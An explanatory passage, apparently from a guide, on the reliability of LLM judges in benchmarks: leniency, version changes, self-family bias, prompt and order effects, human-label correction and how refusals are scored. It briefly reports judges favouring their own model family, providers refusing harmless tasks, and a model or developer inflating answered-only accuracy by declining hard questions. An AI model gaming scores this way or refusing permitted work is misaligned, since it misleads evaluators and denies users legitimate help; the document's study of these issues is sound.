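Judging is easier with a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, together with the right answers and replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model marked every reply correct or incorrect. The ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort made 60 versions of the judge, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

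The judges differed much more in leniency, which the study defines as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. Changing the model could shift leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. The effect on scores is much smaller because leniency covers only the errors. For example, two judges with the average accuracy of 96.5% each make 21 mistakes on 600 replies. If one wrongly passes all 21, while the other wrongly passes 9 and wrongly fails 12, their leniency differs by 57 points. The first overstates the number of correct replies by 21 and the second understates it by 3, so their scores differ by 24 replies, or four percentage points.

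Four points could reverse the order of two models with close scores if a different judge marked each one. If the same judge marks both and is equally lenient with both, most of the effect cancels out. It is harder to establish whether a judge is equally lenient with every model. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors as a judge were false passes, but every reply came from another Google model, so we can't tell from this study whether it is lenient in general or favours Google's replies.

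The accuracy figures may also be too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 replies. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as correct.

The study found no single best judge. In a separate task, where the models rated how toxic sentences were, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten under four combinations of prompt and scale, but ninth under two others.

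### New versions of the same judge

A newer or larger model from the same family may not be a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on data with known verdicts. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable improvement, both between the smallest Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and the next size up (4 billion). Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points in accuracy. On one dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

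Upgrading a judge model can change which replies score well, even if it barely changes the judge's accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They also ran each version twice to see how much the scores would change without an upgrade.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Tau between old and new rankings | Change in the top 30% | Excess over rerunning the same version |
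|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

The new version of Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. An evaluator who compared only the averages might have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable.

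The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote a specific explanation for each, so someone who read a few explanations would not have noticed a problem. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad on 48 pieces of code. A judge that passes a check on one kind of material may therefore fail on another.

### When rankings survive a change of judge

Some benchmarks have changed judges without much effect on the ranking. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can recognise a person from a picture, a voice or a text and answer a question about them. The 11 models stayed in nearly the same order when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the usual judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same model came first each time. The Spearman correlation, another measure of how similar two rankings are, was 0.89 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.91 with GPT-5.6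 Sol.

However, the judge marks only about half of this benchmark. In 359 of the 750 items, the person is missing from the material and the model should decline to answer. A program checks for this by looking for phrases such as "cannot determine", so a new judge cannot change the results on those items. On the items that the judge did mark, the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.66. The rate at which models correctly declined also ranged from under 5% to about 40% in the main results, which probably helped keep the overall order stable.

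Rankings are also more stable when the models are further apart in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges on 20 arena models and found a correlation with the human ranking of around 0.7 for most judges. Earlier studies reported higher correlations, and they attribute the difference to their choice of models, which were stronger and closer together. Even with 20 models, the estimates are imprecise. One judge had a correlation of 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.92.

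The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the number of errors. If a judge reverses a random 10% of its verdicts, a model that should win 60% of its comparisons will win 58%, and one that should win 55% will win 54%. The gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same, and enough comparisons will reveal that order. A judge that gives one company's models an extra ten points can change the order, however many comparisons the evaluator adds.

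### Favouring one's own model family

A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's replies because it is biased or because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by using judges and replies from four open model families. Every judge compared every pair of families on the same 194 requests, in both orders, but no judge marked its own replies.

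Awuni and colleagues checked whether judges favour their own model family by comparing how much support the same replies received from different judges. Comparing a single judge's support for its own family with its support for others is misleading, because the families' replies differed in quality. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased by that measure, with 62% support for Qwen and an average of 46% for the other families, but Qwen's replies were the strongest overall. The Yi judge looks fair because it gave Yi and its rivals about 50% each, even though Yi's replies were the weakest.

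| Family that wrote the reply | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured models from their own family, and the Yi judge did so as much as the Qwen judge. The bias did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on some of the replies, although their two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

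A judge's bias towards its own model family may come partly from familiarity. On average, the judge assigned each token of a reply from its own family about twice the probability it assigned a token from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the bias.

These are older models, and newer judges do not all follow the pattern. Han and Kim compared each judge's verdicts with the human votes. Compared with how each judge treated other companies' models, Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19 points and Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's by 17, but Haiku marked Anthropic's down by 14. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models, but it favoured Anthropic's by 25 points more than the voters did. Knowing which company made a judge is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it does not reliably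 predict which models the judge will favour.

Hiding which model wrote a reply does not solve the problem, since Han and Kim's judges never saw the models' names. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges favour their own replies less, but the preference came back when they removed the differences in style more fully. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. An evaluator who knows that the tested model has such a link to the judge should disclose it.

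### Do mixed panels help?

If judges from different families have different biases, combining their ratings should cancel out some of the bias. This worked when Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Some models consistently rated too high and others too low, and averaging three of them brought the ratings 35% to 37% closer to the human ones.

The objection to using a majority vote is that judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it will be right only 80% of the time.

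When judges' errors are partly correlated, Yang and colleagues use a formula that assumes the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item according to a beta distribution. Its parameters are α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where p is the accuracy of one judge and ρ is the correlation between errors. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, a majority vote of five judges is right about 81% of the time, barely better than the 80% for one judge.

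Correlations this high occur in practice. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore recommends publishing ρ alongside the number of judges.

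Han and Kim's panel did not beat the best single judge either. Its tau was 0.78, compared with 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. But it did better than the other three judges, so a panel would still have been a sensible choice for someone who did not know which judge to trust. Three of the five members were Anthropic models, which makes this a weak test of mixed panels.

A panel's composition can also affect the result. Awuni and colleagues found that it changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented the four families equally. Excluding judges from the same company as a tested model would avoid direct favouritism, but Han and Kim would have lost 31% to 63% of their sample by doing so. If the evaluator publishes every member's verdicts, an outsider can leave out a judge or change the voting rule and see whether the ranking changes.

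### When a judge is upgraded or retired

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, changed the judges for three of the tests in its Intelligence Index in August 2026. It switched from GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. Artificial Analysis renumbered the index 4.1.1 and moved all its published results to that version.

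Readers can tell from the version number that they shouldn't compare old scores with new ones, but not how much the new judge changed the scores, because the same release also updated a banking test and corrected errors in its grading. The index also combines several tests, so an overall shift of less than a point could hide a larger shift on a single test. Publishing each model's score on the three tests under both judges would have shown the new judge's effect.

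The most direct way to replace a judge is to rescore the stored outputs with the new one, so that every score comes from the same judge. This can be cheap. Han and Kim collected more than 50,000 verdicts for about $157. But the evaluator must have kept the full replies, and scores from the old judge will remain in other people's papers. Keeping the old verdicts online next to the new ones lets readers relate those scores to the new ones.

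If some of the old replies are missing, the evaluator can run both judges on the same items for a while. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls on items chosen to cover good and bad work. If the new judge gives more than half the items the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it changes the ranking of the items more than rerunning either judge would, the evaluator needs to rescore the old outputs. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, converting the old scores to new ones may be enough.

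A small trial can detect that a new judge model scores differently but underestimate the difference. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 proposals in the trial and by 0.73 on the larger set. The two versions put 12.5% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off in the trial and 33% in the larger set. Converting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%.

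An overlap requires the old judge to still be available, and it won't be if the provider replaces it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests keeping a fixed set of items with human marks and having the current judge mark them again at regular intervals. The items and the human marks never change, so a shift in the gap between judge and humans must come from the judge. Li simulated a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method detected it in all 60 runs. The method uses a statistical test that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

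An evaluator can avoid being forced to replace a judge by using one with public weights. JudgeArena, software by Lushtaku and colleagues, runs several established benchmarks with any judge the user chooses, and saves each run's settings, software versions and verdicts. On English arena requests, the open Gemma 4 31B agreed with human votes as well as the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash did, with a kappa of 0.17 for both, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts compared with $0.47 for Gemini.

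Lushtaku and colleagues ran almost all their judges through OpenRouter, so they could lose their exact set-up, as Sarkar did when a commercial service withdrew open models. They also warn that JudgeArena scores will probably not be comparable between versions and do not match the benchmarks' official leaderboards. Open judges can also be biased. In Awuni and colleagues' study, all four judges that favoured their own model family had public weights. But anyone with a copy of the weights can test for that bias years later.

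## How the judge is instructed, how steady it is, and whether it is right

Even when an evaluator uses a single snapshot of one judge, the verdicts on the same replies can vary with the judge's instructions, the order in which it reads two replies, and chance. A judge that always gives the same verdicts may still be wrong, so the evaluator has to test its accuracy separately.

### What the instructions ask for

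A judge's prompt usually includes instructions for deciding which reply is better. The standard Arena-Hard instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, compare both replies with it and correct any mistakes. The judge must then consider whether each reply is helpful, relevant and concise, and finish with one of five labels, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". An evaluator could reasonably change any of these instructions.

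Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured the effects of such changes. The judge, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, compared stored replies by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to each of 500 Arena-Hard requests, seeing each pair in both orders. Yorke wrote eight versions of the judge's instructions, ran each at least twice on the same day, and recorded whether GPT-4.1 mini won, tied or lost on each request. The table shows four of the versions. Its last column subtracts the changes in outcome that would occur if the two versions being compared were each rerun without alteration.

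| Instructions | Change in average score | Requests with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, run again | About 1 point | 21.2% | None |
| Standard, plus a sentence calling the request a coding task | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy comes first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed when accuracy was put first, but about three-quarters of those changes would have happened anyway. Without the reruns, a reader would attribute all of them to putting accuracy first. The sentence about coding mainly affected the mathematics requests, for which it was false.

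The verdict-only version had a much larger effect, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. That version also dropped the instructions to write an answer and correct mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. It was steadier, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but Yorke had no human labels to show which version was more accurate.

In one programming request, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three supplied examples and o3-mini's passed them all. Under the standard instructions, the judge declared the failing program the clear winner. It chose the working program when told to put accuracy first, but it also did so when Yorke repeated the standard instructions three months later. If each version had been run only once, the new wording would have seemed to cause a change that may have been chance.

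The same problem affects a result in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which put ten questions to two small OpenAI judges under two prompts, 20 times each. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. The second prompt was more than a rewording, because it also told the judge to think step by step. On close questions, the majority could also have changed by chance.

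### Rubrics, and what the judge can see

Many evaluators have the judge check each requirement in a rubric instead of rating overall quality. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 such checks of research reports and coding agents' work. In one case, the rubric required that an agent not reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refused to hand over a secret key but broke the requirement by citing the hidden rule as its reason. A judge passed it because the key was safe.

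Peng and colleagues score judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the rate at which a judge passes work that meets a requirement and the rate at which it fails work that does not. Guessing gives 50%. On the coding tasks, telling the judge to pass work only if it explicitly and completely met the requirement raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures are rough because they come from a fifth of the benchmark, but they suggest that a prompt that improves one judge's accuracy may reduce another's.

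Every judge tested also became less accurate, often by ten points or more, when a call contained four or five requirements about a coding task. An evaluator who batches requirements to save money should therefore publish the batch size.

A judge also needs to see the material that the reply was supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give it. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When given the passages too, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

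On a larger set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. But adding material can also make judgments worse. When the judges checked news summaries, giving them the article improved their precision (the share of a judge's complaints that point to a real error), and adding a correct reference summary then removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may treat one good summary as the only good one, whereas a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer.

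The judge's verdict also needs a parser. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements had no readable verdict because the judge hit the token limit while still explaining its reasoning. Requiring a fixed format with a separate verdict field almost eliminated these failures. An outsider therefore needs the full text sent to the judge for each item, including any source or reference, along with the verdict format and the rule for handling outputs that can't be parsed.

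### Judging each pair in both orders

Some judges favour a reply because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 17 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of replies in which one reply is objectively better, and showed them each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed about 2% of the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 37% of Qwen 3 8B's and 38% of GPT-4o-mini's. The average was 17%, compared with 10% on the easier MT-Bench.

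Yagubyan also reports an order effect. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured response A in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions (72%), which the paper treats as a preference for the first reply. This is weak evidence about order because GPT-4o-mini had also written response A for every question, and Yagubyan concedes that the judge may have favoured its own model's work.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, but the evaluator must then decide how to count conflicting verdicts. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 requests. It picks X in both orders on 48 requests and Y in both orders on 22, and on the other 30 it picks whichever reply comes first. If those 30 count as ties worth half a win each, X scores 63%. If the evaluator drops them, X scores 48 out of 70, or 69%.

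Counting conflicts as ties, as Han and Kim did, is usually the better choice because it keeps every request in the score. But it pulls scores towards 50%, so a real gap between two models will look smaller. The evaluator should report these conflicts separately from pairs that the judge called a tie in both orders. A 30% conflict rate means that the order of the answers is affecting the judge's verdicts, while a 30% rate of true ties may only mean that the two models are similar.

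If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers X in the other, Yorke's main analysis counts a win for X. Counting such cases as ties instead reduced the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

### Ten reruns at temperature zero

Ayyagari held everything fixed to measure only the variation due to chance. Four judges each marked stored replies from ten models on three benchmarks ten times, at temperature zero. They compared each reply with a fixed baseline reply on an older version of Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, and scored each reply from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed about which reply was better.

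| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |

Gemini's 4.94% is an average over all the Arena-Hard comparisons, but its verdict varied on only 12.5% of them. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. It gave the same verdict all ten times on the other 87.5%.

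The true rates may be higher. The study ran on Google's cloud platform with caching left on, so the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of running the judge again. If it did this more often for Haiku, that would explain part of Haiku's apparent steadiness.

Rankings changed much less than individual verdicts. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed between more than half of the pairs of runs. No judge moved any model from beating the baseline to losing to it.

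A stable ranking can still be imprecise. Ayyagari estimated how much the results would vary with a different sample of requests and found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to tell apart. A perfectly steady judge would have left the same number unresolved, so it would help to add requests but not reruns.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of other studies. Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6% at temperature 1.0, but defines it as the share of runs that differ from the majority. If three of ten runs differ, the flip rate is 30%, but 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 47%. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the replies between runs, which may account for some of the 13.6%.

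Yorke's 21.2% is higher than any of Ayyagari's rates, probably for several reasons. Yorke chose two models that performed almost equally well, so many comparisons were close, and each outcome combines two verdicts. The judge also wrote out its reasoning, and versions of the judge that gave no reasoning changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes.

### How the average stays still while verdicts change

Between Yorke's first two runs with the standard instructions, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out. If each change were worth half a win, the net seven changes towards GPT-4.1 mini would move the average over about 500 requests by 0.7 points. If all 105 had gone in one direction, it would have moved by more than ten points.

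Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and a rerun reversed the winner on only 2.0% of requests. Reruns changed 43% of tied outcomes, compared with about 5% of those with a large margin.

This is acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether two models are about equally good. Rankings on a long leaderboard are less stable because many models have similar scores. When Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring method, three identical runs put it 11th, 7th and 11th.

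An unsteady judge most affects people who rely on individual verdicts. Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one on 500 requests, then reads the ones where the outcome got worse. At Yorke's rate, about 50 requests could appear on that list even if the developer had only rerun the judge on the same replies. Yorke suggests that similar problems could affect training data made from a judge's preferences, safety reviews that flag individual replies, and contracts that require a certain pass rate, but the study did not test any of these uses.

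Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the judge's verdict steadier. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, three runs matched it 90% of the time and eleven matched it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, 15 runs matched it only 90% of the time. An evaluator could save money by repeating runs only on close calls.

But the 50-run majority only shows which verdict the judge gives most often, and that verdict can be wrong. If a judge picks the worse of two replies 70% of the time, a majority of eleven votes will pick it 92% of the time. Peng and colleagues compared votes with human labels and found that nearly all the improvement came from the first three to five votes. The judge made the remaining errors consistently.

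### Steady judges that are wrong

Norman and colleagues measured both steadiness and accuracy in the same judges. The table shows the results for four of them on JudgeBench. The rerun column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with itself on reruns | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Kappa with the correct verdict |
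|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 25% | 0.28 |

Qwen and Opus were almost equally steady, but Qwen was far less accurate. An evaluator who checked only reruns would have preferred Qwen to Kimi. All the judges ran with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so the figures may understate how accurate some of them can be.

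Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record which reply people preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record which reply was correct. A judge's agreement with people's preferences is therefore poor evidence that it can spot a wrong answer.

On agent tasks, the best judges were about as accurate as the human labellers. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item independently, then settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Against these final labels, the human labellers averaged 94.5% balanced accuracy on research reports and 90.5% on coding tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding tasks. The researchers had removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so both people and judges would probably do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

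A judge's overall score can hide poor performance on one kind of requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% overall on the coding tasks, with 86% to 88% on three of the four kinds of requirement but only 72% on requirements about tool use. These are hard to check because the evidence may be scattered through a record that averages 49,000 tokens. Judges with similar overall scores also made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding tasks, where it treated optional steps as compulsory, but too lenient on research reports.

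### Checking a judge against people

The most useful check is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a random sample of the replies it marked, drawn separately for each tested model and each important category. At least two people should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or which model wrote it. How often they agree shows how clear the task is. If they often disagree, the evaluator should rewrite the criteria before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

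For each category, the evaluator can then report how often the judge wrongly passed a reply and how often it wrongly failed one. Small categories give imprecise results. With 50 labels and 85% agreement, the 95% interval extends about ten percentage points either way.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as well as the percentage of agreement, testing both orders, running the judge at least three times without caching, and using at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. Kappa can be much lower than the percentage. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 84% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.46, partly because the percentage leaves out comparisons people called ties. Two public benchmarks are useful for choosing a judge, but Llama's results suggest they cannot replace a sample from the evaluator's own test.

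### Correcting a judged score with a small human sample

A sample of replies marked by people can also correct the final score. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a judge to mark many replies and people to mark a few, then subtracts the judge's average error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

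Suppose a judge marks 2,000 summaries and passes 1,600, or 80%. People and the judge then both mark a separate random sample of 200. The judge passes 160 of these, but people find that it wrongly passed 24 and wrongly failed 4. The judge therefore overstated the pass rate by (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 points, so the corrected score for the 2,000 summaries is 70%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to:

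Standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m]

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of replies that only the judge marked, and m is the number that people marked too. The judge and people disagree on a share d of those m replies, and b is the judge's average error. In the example, the standard error is √[0.16/2,000 + (0.14 − 0.01)/200], or 2.7 points.

| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
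| Judge alone, 2,000 summaries | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| People alone, 200 summaries | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| Judge corrected by people | 70% | 65% to 75% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it does not contain the corrected score because it does not account for the judge's errors. The corrected estimate is only slightly more precise than one from the 200 human labels alone, and about as precise as one from 290. With a better judge that disagreed with people on only 8 of the 200 summaries, the corrected interval would be about 3.4 points either way. Matching that without a judge would take about 700 human labels.

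When comparing two systems, the evaluator should label a random sample of replies from each and correct each system's judged scores separately, because the judge may treat the systems differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a hypothetical student who tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an assistant. The judge favours long replies and the new mode shortens them, so the judged scores show no measurable benefit. After the student labels 15 random replies from each version, without knowing which version wrote them, the corrected scores show that the mode helps.

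The method works even with a biased judge, provided the labels are good and the sample is random. If people label only the replies that look doubtful, they will find more errors than usual and the correction will be too large. If the labellers favour long replies, the corrected score will have the same bias. An outsider can check the calculation if the evaluator publishes how it drew the sample and, for every reply in it, the judge's verdict and each person's label.

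## Refusals, invalid outputs and failed runs: what to count

Most large evaluations leave some items without a normal verdict. The model may have declined to answer, the connection may have dropped, or the judge may have refused to grade the reply. The evaluator can rerun these items, count them as wrong or leave them out. In the example below, the same outputs score 60% under one rule and 86% under another.

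### Why an answer is missing

The right treatment depends on the cause, so the evaluator first has to sort the missing answers.

| Cause | How to detect it | How detection can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on safety grounds | A status flag from the provider, or a judge that reads the reply | The call succeeds, so the error log shows nothing |
| Admission of not knowing | A judge, or a fixed code for declining | A search for "I cannot" confuses it with a safety refusal |
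| Filter block | A status flag, often with an empty reply | An empty reply looks like a network fault |
| Unreadable text | The parser finds no answer | Refusals and oddly formatted answers end up here too |
| Output cut off | A status flag, or a token count equal to the limit | The parser may pick up a number from the unfinished working |
| Time-out | The harness's clock | A slow server looks the same as a slow model |
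| Network or server error | An error code | An error that recurs on one item may be a block |
| Judge refuses to grade | A status flag on the judge's call | The harness may mark the tested model wrong |

A refusal is easy to misclassify because the request still succeeds. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. In one experiment, they removed the images that some questions referred to. GPT-5 mini often returned a correctly formatted reply with an empty answer field and a note that the figure was missing. A harness that checks only for errors would log such a reply as a success, while one that checks only for an answer would log it as a parse failure.

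Other refusals contain no text. In *Mizan*, a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) found that some apparently empty replies from Claude Fable 5 were flagged as refusals. Companies name these flags differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A harness that recognises only one company's flag would report no refusals for the others and attribute their missing answers to something else. Bellibatlu and colleagues store the original flag with every call, so outsiders can reclassify the calls. However, they put all the flags in one category, so their refusal rates include filter blocks.

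A model can also decline in ordinary prose without triggering any flag, so a person or a program has to read the reply. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by telling the model to reply with either an answer or a code for its reason for declining, such as missing information.

### Strict accuracy, coverage and the range of possible scores

Suppose a test has 100 items. The model gets 60 right and 10 wrong, refuses 25, and gives 5 unreadable replies. In the formulas, N is the number of items, C the number right, W the number wrong and M the number missing.

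| Figure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | C / N | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Answered-only accuracy | C / (C + W) | 60 / 70 = 85.7% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Lowest possible score | C / N | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Highest possible score | (C + M) / N | 90 / 100 = 90% |

Strict accuracy equals answered-only accuracy multiplied by coverage, so a reader who has any two of these can work out the third. Strict accuracy is also the lowest possible score, because it counts every missing item as wrong. Counting every missing item as correct gives the highest possible score.

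The range from 60% to 90% stays 30 points wide as long as 30% of the answers are missing, however long the test is, unlike a confidence interval, which shrinks as items are added. If a second model answers every item and scores 75%, readers cannot tell from the results which model could solve more of the questions.

Checking the missing items by hand can narrow the range. If a person reads the five replies the parser could not and finds three right answers and two wrong ones, the range becomes 63% to 88%. The 25 refusals contain no answers to mark, so they account for all of the remaining uncertainty. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of missing answers for each cause and each model, because a reader given only the total of 30 could not work out how much a better parser would narrow the range.

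### The case for counting refusals as wrong

JMed48k counts refusals, unreadable replies, technical errors and missing outputs as wrong, so every model's accuracy is calculated over the same number of questions. Xun and colleagues argue that a model should not be able to raise its apparent accuracy by declining difficult questions. They add that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and a refusal is not a correct answer.

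The objection is that the resulting score doesn't separate a model's inability to answer from its unwillingness to answer or its sensible decision not to guess. JMed48k, for example, asked 2,579 questions with and without their images to measure how much the images helped. GPT-5 mini scored 72.3% with the images and 49.2% without them, but it refused 524 of the questions (20.3%) when the images were missing. The apparent benefit of the images therefore depends on how the evaluator treats those refusals.

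| Treatment of the 524 refusals | Benefit of the images |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 23.1 points |
| Leave the questions out | 12.2 points |
| Fill in the accuracy of a forced guess | 18.1 points |

For the third figure, the researchers sent the refused questions again and told the model to give its best guess. GPT-5 mini got 24.5% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The model had therefore mostly refused questions it could not answer without the image. Counting 24.5% of the 524 refusals as correct raises the score without images by five points, which lowers the benefit of the images from 23.1 points to 18.1.

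Xun and colleagues consider both alternatives better measures of how the model uses images than their strict rule. That is convincing for the forced guess but less so for leaving the questions out. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini got about 66% of the 524 questions right with the images, up from about 25% without them. This gain is larger than on the other questions, so leaving the 524 out removes the cases in which the images helped most.

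### The case for leaving refusals out

AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* sets out the opposite policy. The website, which tests models on a fixed schedule, says some providers refuse entirely harmless tasks. It calls a refusal "a content decision, not a measure of ability", so it drops the task and scores the model on the others. It shows coverage next to the score, for example "5/7 tasks", and names the declined tasks on the model's page.

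The website also states the main objection, that the declined tasks tend to be the hard ones. Suppose two equally able models take a test with 70 easy items and 30 hard ones. Each could solve 63 of the easy items and 9 of the hard ones. Model A answers every item, while model B declines all the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items right | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Hard items right | 9 of 30 | Declined all 30 |
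| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Strict accuracy | 72% | 63% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 72% | 90% |

Model B gains 18 points under the answered-only rule by skipping questions it would probably have got wrong. In general, skipping an item raises a model's expected answered-only accuracy whenever its chance of getting that item right is below its average chance on the other items it answers. A developer could exploit this by training a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. The strict rule understates B's ability, putting it nine points behind an equally able model.

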